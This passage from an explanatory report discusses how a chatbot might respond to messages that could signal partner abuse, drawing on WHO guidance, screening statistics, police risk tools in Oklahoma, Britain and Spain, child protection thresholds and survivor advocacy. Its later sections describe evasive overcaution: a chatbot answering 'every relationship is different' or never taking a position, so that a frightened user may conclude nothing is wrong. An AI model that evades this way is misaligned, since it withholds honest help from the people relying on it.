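| Klem and Peters | Both sides of everyday conflicts | No | Only siding with the user, not abuse labels |
| Yuan and colleagues | Ambiguous situations without abuse | No | Only premature conclusions |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency | The equivalent error in psychiatry | The equivalent error in psychiatry |

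## Choosing a response short of a verdict

A chatbot that could answer the phone message only with "that's normal" or "that's abuse" would be wrong about many of the women who sent it. It can give a graded response, a reply whose strength depends on how likely abuse is. In the worked example, a 43% chance of abuse justified asking a question and pointing out a warning sign, but not saying plainly that the relationship was abusive.

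The table divides a graded response into five steps, with invented wording.

| Step | Example | Evidence it needs | If the step is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "What happens if you don't want him to look?" | Anything that could fit an abusive relationship | She answers, and the conversation moves on |
| Describe the behaviour | "He reads your messages, but you can't read his." | She has said so | She can correct the facts |
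| Name a warning sign | "Some people go silent to put a partner off seeing friends." | The behaviour is more common in abusive relationships than in others | She can explain why it doesn't fit |
| Offer confidential help | "A helpline will talk to you even if you aren't sure." | Some reason for concern, or none if everybody gets the offer | She can ignore it, but her partner may see it |
| State plainly that something is abuse | "Threatening to kill you is abuse." | A serious act, or a clear pattern of control | It may be hard to undo once she has acted on it |

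A user can correct a plain statement more easily if it is about a specific act than if it is about her partner as a person. If the chatbot writes that stopping her from seeing friends is controlling, she can reply that he has never stopped her, but calling him an abuser gives her nothing specific to dispute.

The steps don't have to come in this order. If a woman writes that her husband choked her last night, the AI shouldn't ask her about passcodes first.

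### What health workers do when they suspect abuse

Clinicians also have to respond before they know what is going on at home. The World Health Organization's handbook for them, *Health care for women subjected to intimate partner violence or sexual violence* (2014), says that "support, not diagnosis, is your most important role."

WHO recommends that clinicians ask a woman about violence when they see signs of it, such as injuries she can't explain well or a husband who intrudes on the consultation, whereas the US task force recommends asking every woman. A chatbot can notice signs in what a user asks for, though it can't see injuries. Under WHO's approach, it would ask a woman about her relationship if she wanted help with a letter apologising for not sharing her location, even though she had only asked for the letter. It wouldn't ask someone who wanted a poem for an anniversary.

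The handbook suggests first mentioning that many women have problems with a partner, then asking directly whether she is afraid of him or whether he tries to control her. It warns that some women dislike the words "violence" and "abuse". It also advises against leading questions, which could be a particular problem for a chatbot. If a chatbot asks "That must have frightened you, didn't it?" and she agrees, it may treat her answer as evidence when the answer mostly reflects its own suggestion.

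People may be fairly open with a machine. *Strategies for preventing gender‐based violence in healthcare services* (del Risco Sánchez, Zambrano and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 review of six trials, in which women disclosed more partner violence when they filled in a questionnaire on a computer than on paper or face to face. However, those women were in clinics, not using a phone that a partner might pick up.

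Once a woman discloses violence, WHO's *Responding to intimate partner violence and sexual violence against women* (2013) recommends that health workers offer at least "first-line support". The handbook divides this into five tasks, with the initials LIVES:

- Listen to her closely and without judging.
- Inquire about her needs and concerns, which may be about money or childcare as much as violence.
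- Validate what she says, for example by telling her that she isn't to blame.
- Enhance her safety by discussing how much danger she is in and where she could go.
- Support her by putting her in touch with services and with people she trusts.

WHO tells clinicians that they don't need to convince a woman to leave a violent relationship or go to the police, and that trying to could do more harm than good. So a clinician can say bluntly that nobody deserves to be hit and still leave the decision to her.

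The phone message doesn't disclose violence. When clinicians suspect violence but the woman hasn't mentioned it, WHO advises them not to press her. It recommends that they tell her what services exist, offer information about how violence affects health, and offer another appointment. A chatbot can do most of this, but it can only invite the user to write again, not schedule an appointment.

### Using a second question to decide how strong the reply should be

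Asking a follow-up question is a simple form of two-stage testing, in which a first test picks out people who might have a problem and a second test looks at them more closely. Suppose 1,000 women fill in WAST, the eight-question screening tool, and those it flags then answer the four HARK questions. If 200 of the women have an abusive partner, the accuracy figures given earlier would produce these results:

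| Result | Abusive partner | No abusive partner | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAST doesn't flag her | 26 | 712 | 4% |
| Only WAST flags her | 35 | 84 | 29% |
| Both flag her | 139 | 4 | 97% |

If a clinic counts only the last row as positive, it misses 61 of the 200 women with an abusive partner, compared with 26 if it uses WAST alone. A graded response still reaches some of those 61, because women in the middle row are told about a warning sign and given a helpline. Their 29% probability of abuse justifies that response under the earlier assumptions, but not a verdict.

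The 97% is too high because it depends on the two tests making errors independently, and the same bad week may cause a false positive on both. If HARK wrongly flagged half of the 88 women whom WAST wrongly flagged, the probability in the last row would fall to about 76%.

The second stage can also assess danger. Feltner and colleagues report that in the New Zealand emergency department trial, staff asked women who had reported abuse whether they, or any children or older people at home, were in danger. If so, staff told the clinician and referred the woman to a social worker or community specialist. A chatbot needs to ask about both abuse and danger, since a relationship can be clearly abusive without an immediate risk of injury.

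### Giving everyone the information

Some clinics give every patient information about abuse, so that nobody has to disclose anything to get it. One version is called CUES (Confidentiality, Universal Education + Empowerment, and Support). *An Evidence-Based Intervention to Address Domestic and Sexual Violence in Health Settings* (National Health Resource Center on Domestic Violence, 2019) includes a script in which the clinician explains what has to be reported to the authorities, then gives the patient two cards about relationships and health, one of them for a friend or relative. The back of each card lists places to call or text.

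The Minnesota Department of Health recommends CUES because screening can miss people who aren't ready to talk. Futures Without Violence's *The evidence behind CUES an intervention to address intimate partner violence* adds that patients can pass the information on. The approach also avoids much of the trade-off between the two errors. A card given to everybody makes no claim about anyone's relationship, so it can't mislabel one, and it still reaches women whom a questionnaire would miss.

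The best evidence comes from two trials of a similar approach in American family planning clinics. The approach addresses partner violence and reproductive coercion, which means pressuring a woman to get pregnant or interfering with her contraception. The first trial, *A family planning clinic partner violence intervention to reduce risk* (2011), covered 906 women aged 16 to 29 at four clinics in northern California. Among women who had recently experienced partner violence, the odds of being pressured into pregnancy were 71% lower at clinics with specially trained counsellors.

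Women at those clinics were also more likely to end a relationship because it was unhealthy or felt unsafe, whether or not they had reported partner violence (odds ratio 1.63, confidence interval 1.01 to 2.63). Some who had reported none may have recognised control that the survey didn't count as violence, and others may have left partners who weren't abusive. Information can affect relationships even when nobody gives a verdict, and it may sometimes do harm.

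*A family planning clinic-based intervention to address reproductive coercion* (Miller, Tancredi and colleagues, 2016) then tested the approach with 3,687 women at 25 clinics in western Pennsylvania. Staff were supposed to give every woman a palm-sized brochure and talk with her about relationships, which usually took less than a minute. In practice, 73% got the brochure and 68% had the conversation.

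This larger trial found no overall reduction in partner violence (risk ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.38) or reproductive coercion (1.50, 0.95 to 2.35). A fall in violence of more than about 16% is therefore unlikely. Women who had reported several forms of reproductive coercion at the start seemed to benefit after a year, but that result came from a check on the statistical model and needs repeating.

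The brochure did better at spreading information. A year later, the women gave these answers about the national domestic violence hotline:

| | Clinics using the approach | Other clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the hotline | 93% | 87% |
| Had shared the number | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Had called it | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Many more women shared the number than called it, which favours the second card. But among women who had reported recent violence or coercion at the start, those at the intervention clinics were no more likely than those at the other clinics to use services for partner violence.

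A Kenyan version had similar effects on knowledge. *Effects of a clinic-based reproductive empowerment intervention on proximal outcomes* followed 659 women at six clinics in and around Nairobi, and awareness of services rose more at the clinics using the approach. The researchers didn't assign the clinics at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. *Strategies to address reproductive coercion and intimate partner violence in Nairobi* drew on interviews with 35 clients and 12 providers. Some clients had recognised abuse for the first time, but stigma put people off referrals.

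### Three replies to the phone message

Suppose the chatbot gets the message about the phone and the two days of silence. This reply would miss abuse:

> Two days of sulking is pretty common, and he probably just felt left out. You could let him know you missed him, and maybe invite him along next time. If the phone thing bothers you, you could tell him calmly how it makes you feel.

This is decent advice for Anna, who had a row with her boyfriend, but awful advice for Carla, whose boyfriend's silences have almost stopped her seeing people. It implies that she has to make up for seeing a friend, and if her boyfriend comes along next time, she can't talk to her friend alone. The reply also contains no questions, so she has no reason to mention that she is frightened.

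The next reply overreacts:

> No, this isn't normal. He's using surveillance and the silent treatment to control you, and men like this only get worse. You need to get out. Tell him tonight that it's over.

Now the reply is wrong about Anna and gives her no way to find out. It may be right about Carla's boyfriend, but following it would still put her in danger, because she would tell him before she is somewhere safe, which WHO also warns against. The line about men getting worse has some basis, since WHO asks clinicians to explain that partner violence tends to continue and may become worse. But that advice is for women who have been subjected to violence, and this woman hasn't described any.

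A graded reply could go like this:

> If he might read this chat, it's safer to continue it on a device he can't get into. I can't tell from this whether something's wrong. Some couples read each other's messages and neither minds. It's more worrying if you can't say no, or if he goes quiet to put you off seeing friends. What happens when you don't want him to look? Are you ever scared of how he'll react? You can also talk it through with a confidential helpline, even if you aren't sure anything is wrong.

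This reply says that the message is ambiguous and asks for the facts that would clarify it. Anna can supply them in a line. Carla learns what would be worrying before she has to name it, and that she can get help even if she never writes back. The reply avoids the word "abuse", partly because she might not think it applies to her and partly because her partner might see it.

### How her answer changes the reply

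Suppose Carla answers that his silences scare her and that she has almost stopped seeing people. The chatbot can now be much more direct:

> You shouldn't have to be scared because you saw a friend, and it isn't your fault. Checking your messages and making you afraid to see people is controlling. Has he ever hurt you or threatened you? If you're thinking of leaving, I'd keep that from him until you're somewhere safe. A domestic violence helpline can help you plan, and it's best to call from a phone he can't check.

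Fear alone wouldn't justify all of this. If she had written only "yes, a bit scared", the next step would be to ask what she thinks he might do, since she might be afraid of another evening of sulking or afraid that he will hit her.

Anna might answer that they both look at each other's phones, that either of them could change a passcode without a fuss, and that she walked out of his birthday dinner:

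> Then the phones don't sound like the problem. Two days of silence is a miserable way to handle a row, and you could tell him so. Is there anything about the dinner you'd want to say sorry for too?

The detail about the passcode matters because a controlling man may hand over his own phone in order to demand hers. "We both do it" is therefore less reassuring than "I could stop".

The chatbot can respond to Beth without settling which definition of abuse is right. It can agree with her that the one-way checking is unfair, ask what happens when she objects, and mention that the checking would be more worrying if she began to avoid people because of it.

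### What developers have published

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) addresses a closely related question. OpenAI wrote that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. The company said it would soon introduce new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions.

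The policy suits Anna well and is compatible with WHO's advice to leave the decision to the woman, but it covers only half of what Carla needs. Whether to leave is her decision, but she may also want a straight answer about whether his behaviour is controlling, which is partly a question of fact. The announcement doesn't mention abusive relationships, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT should give her that answer. A list of pros and cons could also leave out the danger of telling him she is leaving.

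OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a later change to the breakup policy. In October 2025 it described work on psychosis and mania. In May 2026 it described efforts to recognise risks that emerge gradually across messages, which at that stage covered self-harm and harm to others. The same approach might suit coercive control, since a woman may mention the phone one week and the friends she no longer sees a month later.

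In its general rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that an assistant can cause harm by doing what the user asks, which creates a conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Its examples are instructions for self-harm and help with violence. The apology letter, in which a woman wants help taking the blame for her boyfriend's jealousy, is a less obvious case of the same conflict.

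Anthropic's guidance is more about judging a relationship than about whether to end it. Anthropic warns Claude against confident judgments based on one side of a story, and wants Claude's advice to be honest and to preserve the user's autonomy. The company calls these principles more nuanced than sycophancy and has begun to monitor how well Claude follows them. A model could heed the warning by never taking a position, so honesty has to be measured too.

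### When careful wording does harm

A cautious reply can avoid the subject. If Carla has explained that she is frightened and cut off from her friends, "every relationship is different" is no help, and she may take it to mean that nothing is wrong. In the interviews cited earlier, abused women wanted health workers to confirm that what was happening to them was abuse. One way to detect evasion is to compare the chatbot's replies to Anna and Carla after they have answered its questions. If the two replies are nearly the same, the chatbot has ignored their answers.

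Even-handed advice about communication, such as "tell him how you feel", "try to see his side" or "agree on a compromise", assumes that both partners can speak freely and that neither will punish the other for it. Under coercive control, those assumptions are false. If Carla tells her boyfriend that his silences frighten her, he learns that he can use them to control her. If she compromises by seeing her friend once a month, she accepts a limit he had no right to set. And if she confronts him with the chatbot's opinion, he finds out that she has been asking for help.

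Asking about fear before suggesting a frank talk is worthwhile, and it delays an ordinary couple's talk by only two messages. If a woman can't avoid a discussion that may turn violent, WHO advises having it in a room she can leave easily, away from any weapons. Advice to pick a quiet evening and use "I" statements would leave out these precautions.

Users may well stop reading a helpline number that appears in every reply. In CUES, a clinician hands over the cards in person and explains them, and nobody has shown that repeating the same line at the bottom of forty replies would have the same effect. It seems better to offer the number once, with a reason connected to what the user wrote, and again if she mentions something more serious. However, one good argument for giving the number to everyone who asks about a relationship is that a boyfriend who finds it on her phone would then learn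 less from it.

That cover doesn't extend to the rest of the conversation. WHO tells clinicians never to raise partner violence unless the woman is alone, and a WHO flowchart rules out asking even when the only other person present is a child over two. A chatbot shouldn't apply this rule literally, because it could then never raise the subject with a woman whose boyfriend reads her phone, and the most closely watched women would get no warning. If the chatbot mentions at the start the risk that someone else will read the conversation, she can move to another device or wait.

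Until she confirms that it is safe, the chatbot can keep its wording discreet and leave out anything about leaving him. Similarly, WHO advises that before a woman takes home written details of an appointment, the clinician should ask how she will keep anyone else from seeing them. These precautions don't make a monitored phone safe, because she may be wrong about what he can see, and even the graded reply above could start an argument if he read it.

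### When to say it plainly

If a woman writes that her partner has strangled her, threatened to kill her, used a weapon on her or forced her to have sex, the chatbot should immediately tell her that this is abuse and that she may be in serious danger. It doesn't need his side of the story first, because if he did what she describes, no missing detail would make it ordinary conflict.

WHO gives clinicians six questions for judging immediate risk:

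- Has the physical violence become more frequent or worse over the past six months?
- Has he ever used a weapon or threatened her with one?
- Has he ever tried to strangle her?
- Does she believe he could kill her?
- Has he ever beaten her while she was pregnant?
- Is he violently and constantly jealous?

A woman who answers yes to at least three of these questions may be at especially high immediate risk. WHO suggests telling her that there is concern for her safety and discussing options such as calling the police or spending the night somewhere else. The cut-off of three is for judging the danger of further violence. Using it to decide whether a relationship is abusive would be a serious mistake, because one yes to the question about strangulation is enough to establish abuse. A low score would not clear Carla's boyfriend either, because most of the questions are about physical violence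 and he controls her without it. In her case, the evidence for a plain statement is the combination of his checking, her fear and her isolation.

A chatbot can call an act dangerous without judging the rest of the relationship. Suppose Carla's boyfriend writes that she threatened him with a kitchen knife. The chatbot can tell him that threatening a partner with a knife is dangerous and help him get somewhere safe. His message doesn't show whether she was attacking him or trying to get past him to the door, so the chatbot should ask what happened just before and shouldn't call her the abusive one.

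## How police and child protection services have set their thresholds

Police forces and child protection agencies can't protect everyone equally, so they have had to decide how much danger justifies each response. Some wrote their thresholds down, and researchers have studied what happened afterwards.

The police tools address a slightly different question from a chatbot. An officer who attends a domestic violence call usually assumes the violence happened and tries to predict whether worse will follow. A "false positive" in these studies is therefore a woman who was flagged as at risk but suffered no serious violence in the following months, even though her partner may well have abused her.

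### A phone call for four women in five

The Lethality Assessment Program began in Maryland, and more than 600 American police agencies have since adopted it. An officer at the scene asks the victim 11 questions, which draw on Campbell's research into women killed by their partners. The first three are whether her partner has used a weapon on her or threatened her with one, whether he has threatened to kill her or her children, and whether she thinks he might try to kill her. A yes to any of these puts her in "high danger", as do four yeses to the other eight, which cover matters such as choking, jealousy, guns and separation. The officer can also put her in that category for another reason. If she is in high danger, the officer phones a domestic violence service and offers to let her speak to an advocate, who talks through ways to stay safe and encourages her to come in.

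*Police Departments' Use of the Lethality Assessment Program* (Messing, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) tested the questions on 254 women in Oklahoma whom police had referred to the study before the program started there. Interviewers asked the women the questions by phone and spoke to them again about seven months later. By then, 28 of the 244 women who answered questions about near-fatal violence had experienced it.

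| Result of the 11 questions | Near-fatal violence later | No near-fatal violence |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | 26 | 170 |
| Not high danger | 2 | 46 |

The officer's questions flag 93% of the women who later suffer near-fatal violence (the sensitivity), but they also flag 79% of the women who don't (a specificity of 21%). An officer learns very little from a flag, because the questions flag about 80% of all the women as being in high danger. A woman's chance of near-fatal violence was 11.5% before the questions and 13.3% after a flag.

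Messing and colleagues accept this because the flag leads to a call. They argue that an unnecessary call takes some of the woman's, the advocate's and the officer's time but does no harm, and that the woman may learn something from it. Failing to call a woman in danger is far worse. In the threshold formula, *H* is tiny and *B* is fairly large, so a very low threshold is right.

Their own figures suggest going further and offering the call to every woman. Asking the questions first avoids 46 calls but misses two women who later suffered near-fatal violence. Counting only those two, the questions are worth asking if an unnecessary call does more than one twenty-third as much harm as a necessary call does good. If an unnecessary call really does no harm, the officer might as well skip the questions. The best reason not to offer everyone the call is probably that advocates have limited time.

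The benefit of the call is less clear. Messing and colleagues compared high-danger women who had spoken to an advocate with high-danger women from before the program. At follow-up, 20% of the women who had spoken to an advocate and 19% of the comparison group had experienced severe violence since the first interview. The women who had spoken to an advocate did better on a score that combined the frequency and severity of physical violence, and more of them had applied for a protection order (41% against 31%). But women who agreed to talk to an advocate may already have been more ready to act, and about 40% of each group missed the follow-up interview.

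Koppa's *Can information save lives?* (2024) avoids some of that problem by using the different dates on which Maryland agencies adopted the program. Where it was in place, killings of women by men fell significantly, mainly because fewer girlfriends were killed. BWJP, an American advocacy organisation, argues in *Lethality Assessment Program for First Responders* that the link to an advocate matters more than the questionnaire. That fits the Oklahoma results, since questions that barely separate the women by risk can't account for much of the program's effect.

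### A high grade for four women in a hundred

British police give far fewer people the grade that leads to a more expensive response. Since 2009 most forces have used DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence form. It has 27 questions, and someone in the force, often the attending officer, then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. A high grade means that serious harm could happen at any time, and the case goes to a meeting where several agencies agree on a plan. Guidance suggests a high grade at 14 yes answers but leaves room for professional judgment.

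Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, checked the grades against later crimes in one large British force. They used 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners, each the first that police had recorded for that couple in at least two years. In 5.6% of cases, police recorded a crime of serious harm against the same victim within a year. For every 10,000 victims, their percentages work out roughly like this:

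| Officer's grade | Serious harm within a year | No recorded serious harm | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 330 | 9% |
| Medium | 151 | 1,860 | 8% |
| Standard | 376 | 7,240 | 5% |

Of the 559 victims who later suffered serious harm, only about 6% had a high grade, and two-thirds had the lowest. If the force had treated every medium case as high too, it would have reached 183 of these victims, but it would have sent more than six times as many cases to those meetings.

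A more serious problem is that the grades hardly separate the two groups. Their area under the curve was 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. When Turner and colleagues gave the same answers to statistical models, the best model reached only about 0.60, so the answers contained little useful information for officers to miss. In 19% of the incidents that reached that stage of the analysis, all 27 answers were "not known", and the researchers had to leave those incidents out.

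Officers tended to give higher grades when a victim described being afraid or said the abuse was getting worse, but neither answer predicted serious harm well. The abuser's criminal record was among the better predictors, though still a weak one. A chatbot should still consider Carla's fear of her boyfriend's silences, because the study was about predicting violent and sexual crimes that reached the police, and her fear is evidence about how she is living now.

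Some high grades probably looked wrong because they led to a meeting that prevented an attack, which made the victim count as a false positive. But officers gave too few high grades for this to explain why they gave lower ones to 94% of the people who came to serious harm.

DASH did better in a later test. *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) risk assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025) started from about 25,000 incidents and found that high grades were about five times as common before deadly violence as in a comparison group. The area under the curve was 0.67, and a shorter form without the unhelpful questions reached 0.80. However, the comparison group contained only cases with no further incident of any kind, so it left out the many cases with further abuse but no deadly violence, which are harder to tell apart from those that end in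 deadly violence. *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) found that DASH answers added almost nothing to a model that also used other police records.

In 2022 police chiefs chose a replacement for DASH called DARA, which is meant to identify coercive control better, according to Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks for domestic abuse*. But 20 of the 39 forces that answered requests for the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* in 2025 were still using DASH. Jess Phillips, the minister in the headline, wanted to make the best of it until something better existed, and thought that what happens after the assessment matters much more than the score. SafeLives, the charity that first developed the form, also accepts in *Risk pathways and our position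 on DASH* that the form needs work, and calls for a review of the whole response to risk.

### A low grade in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how it worked. Police interviewed the woman, reviewed documents and other evidence, and answered 35 mostly yes-or-no questions. The software weighted some answers more heavily and produced one of five risk grades: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. An extreme grade could bring 24-hour protection, while the lowest grades brought mainly follow-up calls.

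Officers could overrule the software but accepted its grade about 95% of the time. They may have deferred to it too readily, or they may simply have agreed with it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's output, which would make it possible to tell.

The New York Times reports that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not release the women's risk grades, but a judicial agency had reviewed 98 such killings, and 55 of those women had a negligible or low grade.

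It is tempting to conclude that the grades were worthless, since more than half of these women were supposedly at little risk. But 83% of active cases in 2024 had grades that low. If that share was similar in earlier years, the other 17% of women accounted for 44% of the reviewed deaths, and their risk was nearly four times as high. Most of the deaths were still in the low grades because most of the women were. (The comparison is crude. Grades change over time, and police protection may have prevented some killings in the higher grades.)

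The ministry replied that killings are too rare to predict well, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported abuse were killed. It added that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also credits VioGén with a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%, though other changes in Spain over those years may explain part of the fall.

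A low grade can do damage when someone treats it as evidence of safety. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. Her family later won a case against the state. But a judge interviewed for the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* treats VioGén as one element among several and sometimes grants orders to women with low grades.

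Spain has since abolished the lowest grade. The change took effect in June 2025 under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which explains it partly in terms of base rates. The old bottom grade, "no apreciado" (roughly "no risk detected"), meant the risk in the general population, while the new one, "low", means the risk to the average woman who is already a victim. The Ministerio del Interior acknowledges that the old name was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that sometimes followed. Officers may now raise the software's grade but not lower it.

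A better name doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the new system because three of the last four women killed there had a low risk grade. Four deaths are too few to judge the system by, and if most women have the same grade, most of those killed will usually have it too.

Partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024. About three-quarters of those women had never come to the attention of the police, so the largest group of missed cases never received a risk grade.

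### Investigating families

Child protection agencies make a series of decisions, each of which generally requires more evidence than the last. In the United States, a hotline worker first decides whether a report deserves an investigation. If it does, an investigator decides whether to substantiate the report, which means recording that the abuse or neglect happened. Most states allow this only if the evidence shows that it more likely than not did. A court must approve keeping a child away from home.

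The first threshold, for looking into a report, is low. Federal figures for 2022 show that hotlines passed on about half of all reports, and that agencies classed fewer than one in five of the children they then looked into as victims. Some of the rest had probably been mistreated too, because investigators can't always prove mistreatment. But a low threshold also means that agencies investigate many families. In 2017 Hyunil Kim, Christopher Wildeman and colleagues estimated that 37% of American children, and 53% of Black children, are the subject of an investigation before they turn 18.

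Scandals have pushed English agencies both towards and away from intervening in families. In Cleveland in 1987, two paediatricians diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children within about five months, relying heavily on a physical sign that other doctors disputed. Social workers took many of the children from their parents, and most later went home. In 2007, the authorities failed to protect Peter Connelly, a toddler known to social workers, who died of his injuries. After the trial in late 2008, applications to take children into care rose by more than a third within a year.

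Some of those extra children may have needed protection all along, so the rise doesn't prove that agencies overreacted. But one death, however terrible, provides almost no evidence of how many other families an agency has misjudged, so it is a poor basis for moving a threshold that applies to all of them.

Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy, reviewed English child protection for the government in 2011 and argued that the search for someone to blame after a death encourages defensive practice, in which workers follow the procedure that protects them from criticism even if it does little for the child. In an earlier study of 45 inquiry reports, Munro found that social workers were slow to revise their first impression of a family. Depending on that impression, this habit can lead them to miss abuse or to see it where there is none, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix it.

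### A published threshold in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about its threshold. In 2016 it began giving hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from county records, such as earlier reports about the family, time in jail and use of public mental health services. At the highest scores, an investigation is the default and a supervisor must approve any exception. At lower scores, staff decide whether to investigate. The county published an account of the model and commissioned an ethical review and an outside evaluation.

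The score estimates the likelihood that the child will be placed outside the home within two years. Placement is a questionable reference standard because it depends on what the agency and the courts do as well as on what the parents have done. If officials have been too quick to remove children from certain families, the model will learn to rate similar families as dangerous. Virginia Eubanks also objected in 2018 that parents who use public services appear in the county's records, while parents who pay for private treatment mostly don't.

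Publishing the threshold let outsiders test its effects. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues calculated that if the county had followed the scores alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county objected that the first figure was hypothetical, since the tool never makes the decision alone. An earlier evaluation by Stanford researchers found that racial gaps in case openings narrowed after the county adopted the tool.

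These findings are compatible, because the tool alone could be worse than the staff and still improve on what the staff did before they had it. Neither finding shows which families the county investigated wrongly, because showing that would require a better reference standard than placement.

Allegheny's staff also seem to have used the score more critically than one might expect from Spain's 95% figure. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other information.

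### What carries over to a chatbot

The contrast between Oklahoma and Britain supports setting a separate threshold for each response. A call to an advocate took little enough effort that Oklahoma police could offer it to four women in five, but a meeting of several agencies took too much to offer that widely. A chatbot that mentions a helpline is closer to the Oklahoma example, but it does less than the officer, who dials the number and hands over the phone. A number on a screen is more like the printed list of services in the Illinois trial, which few of the women used. A very low threshold would be easier to justify for a chatbot that could immediately connect a willing user to an advocate.

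The questions themselves don't transfer to an AI adviser's conversations. Suppose a woman has separated from her husband, who is out of work and owns a hunting rifle, and her eldest child isn't his. She would answer yes to four of the eight secondary questions, enough for "high danger", though none of her answers describes abuse. That score makes some sense when an officer has just come to a violent incident at her home, but it would be absurd in a conversation about an ordinary separation. Carla would probably fall below the cut-off, as she would with WHO's six questions about immediate risk.

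Spain's trouble with its bottom grade applies more directly to chatbots. If a chatbot finds nothing alarming in the message about the phone, it should say that it has heard very little about the relationship. Otherwise someone may treat "this doesn't sound abusive" as evidence of safety, as the judge did with Escarraman's grade.

Police and social workers can also investigate. Under the Spanish rules, officers should try to check the woman's account against other sources, including witnesses and the accused man, and they have up to 72 hours to settle the initial grade. An American child protection investigator can visit the home and interview the children. Both can therefore respond to a weak suspicion by gathering more evidence, whereas a chatbot can only ask the same person another question.

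Police and child protection services, though, can use state power against people they wrongly suspect. A wrongly accused parent may face a search of the home or lose a child for months, which is why the law gives parents a hearing and a right of appeal. A chatbot can't force anyone to do anything, so its wrong labels will usually do less harm. But Anna's boyfriend gets no hearing, and he may never learn why she left. If a company began passing its chatbot's suspicions to the police, the chatbot's errors could also lead to state action, and a threshold suited to offering a phone number would be far too low. Many survivor advocates would oppose such reports for the same reasons they oppose mandatory reporting.

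## What survivor advocates ask for

Survivor advocates work in shelters, on helplines and in courts, mostly with people who have an abusive partner or ex-partner. Many of those people will be back home with the partner the same evening. Advocates generally follow four principles:

- Believe the person.
- Let her decide what to do.
- Keep what she tells you confidential.
- Don't press her to leave.

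These rules cover how to treat someone who has asked for help. They don't include a way for an adviser to work out whether a relationship is abusive, because people who go to a shelter have usually answered that question already, which is often not true of chatbot users.

### Letting her decide

Carla's boyfriend has frightened her out of seeing her friends, and an adviser who tells her to leave him would be controlling her too. She also knows him better than any adviser does. Arlene Weisz, Richard Tolman and Daniel Saunders found in 2000 that women's own predictions were a better guide to further severe violence than any other single risk factor in their study.

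Those predictions can still be wrong. Jacquelyn Campbell reported in 2004 that only about half of the women whose partners killed or nearly killed them had recognised the danger. So an advocate who lets Carla decide should still tell her about the risks, including that separation can be dangerous. The advocate should also help her plan for separation if she wants to go, and keep helping her if she stays.

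Gene Feder and colleagues reviewed interview studies in 2006 and found that abused women didn't want health workers to tell them what to do. The responses they found helpful also depended on how ready they were to deal with the abuse, which is hard for an AI adviser to judge from a few typed lines.

It is also hard to grade a chatbot on how well it respects a survivor's autonomy. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three people with training or experience in victim advocacy rated 250 replies from conversational systems to questions about abuse through technology. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.63 for empathy but only 0.36 for "Voice and Choice". They settled their differences by discussion. A developer who wants a model to respect autonomy would first have to settle the same differences, such as whether "please call a helpline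 tonight" is an offer or pressure.

### Confidentiality and mandatory reporting

Most US states require health workers to report some injuries to the police, and a few have laws specifically about partner violence. Such a law can help a woman who is too frightened to call the police herself, and her partner may be less likely to blame her if the doctor had no choice. Many advocates oppose these laws because they take the decision away from her and may discourage her from seeing a doctor.

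Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,500 survivors who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had avoided asking someone for help because that person might have to report the abuse. Most of those whose abuse had been reported said the report made their situation worse. This is fairly strong evidence that reporting deters people from seeking help, but the survey may overstate how often reports make things worse, because survivors whom a report had helped may have had less need to contact a hotline.

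Survivors also disagree about mandatory reporting to the police. When Michael Rodriguez and colleagues (2001) surveyed women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania, 56% of those who had recently experienced abuse supported it, compared with 71% of the others. Most of the abused women who objected would have accepted a report made with the patient's consent.

Fear of official records also came up in Finland, where Mielismäki and Husso (2025) interviewed 25 people, five of them survivors, for *Ethical Implications of AI-Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support*. One survivor said she would confide in a church deacon but not in the authorities, who "always document and save everything" and might take her children. For this reason, survivors liked the idea of asking a chatbot anonymously. Professionals in the study worried that if users were anonymous, nobody would connect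 one incident with the next or notice a child in danger.

A chatbot may keep more of a record than users expect. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) distinguishes privacy, a person's control over her own information, from confidentiality, the duty of someone she has told. American advocates funded under the Violence Against Women Act generally can't disclose identifying information without the survivor's written consent. In *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, NNEDV tells advocates that popular chatbots don't meet this standard.

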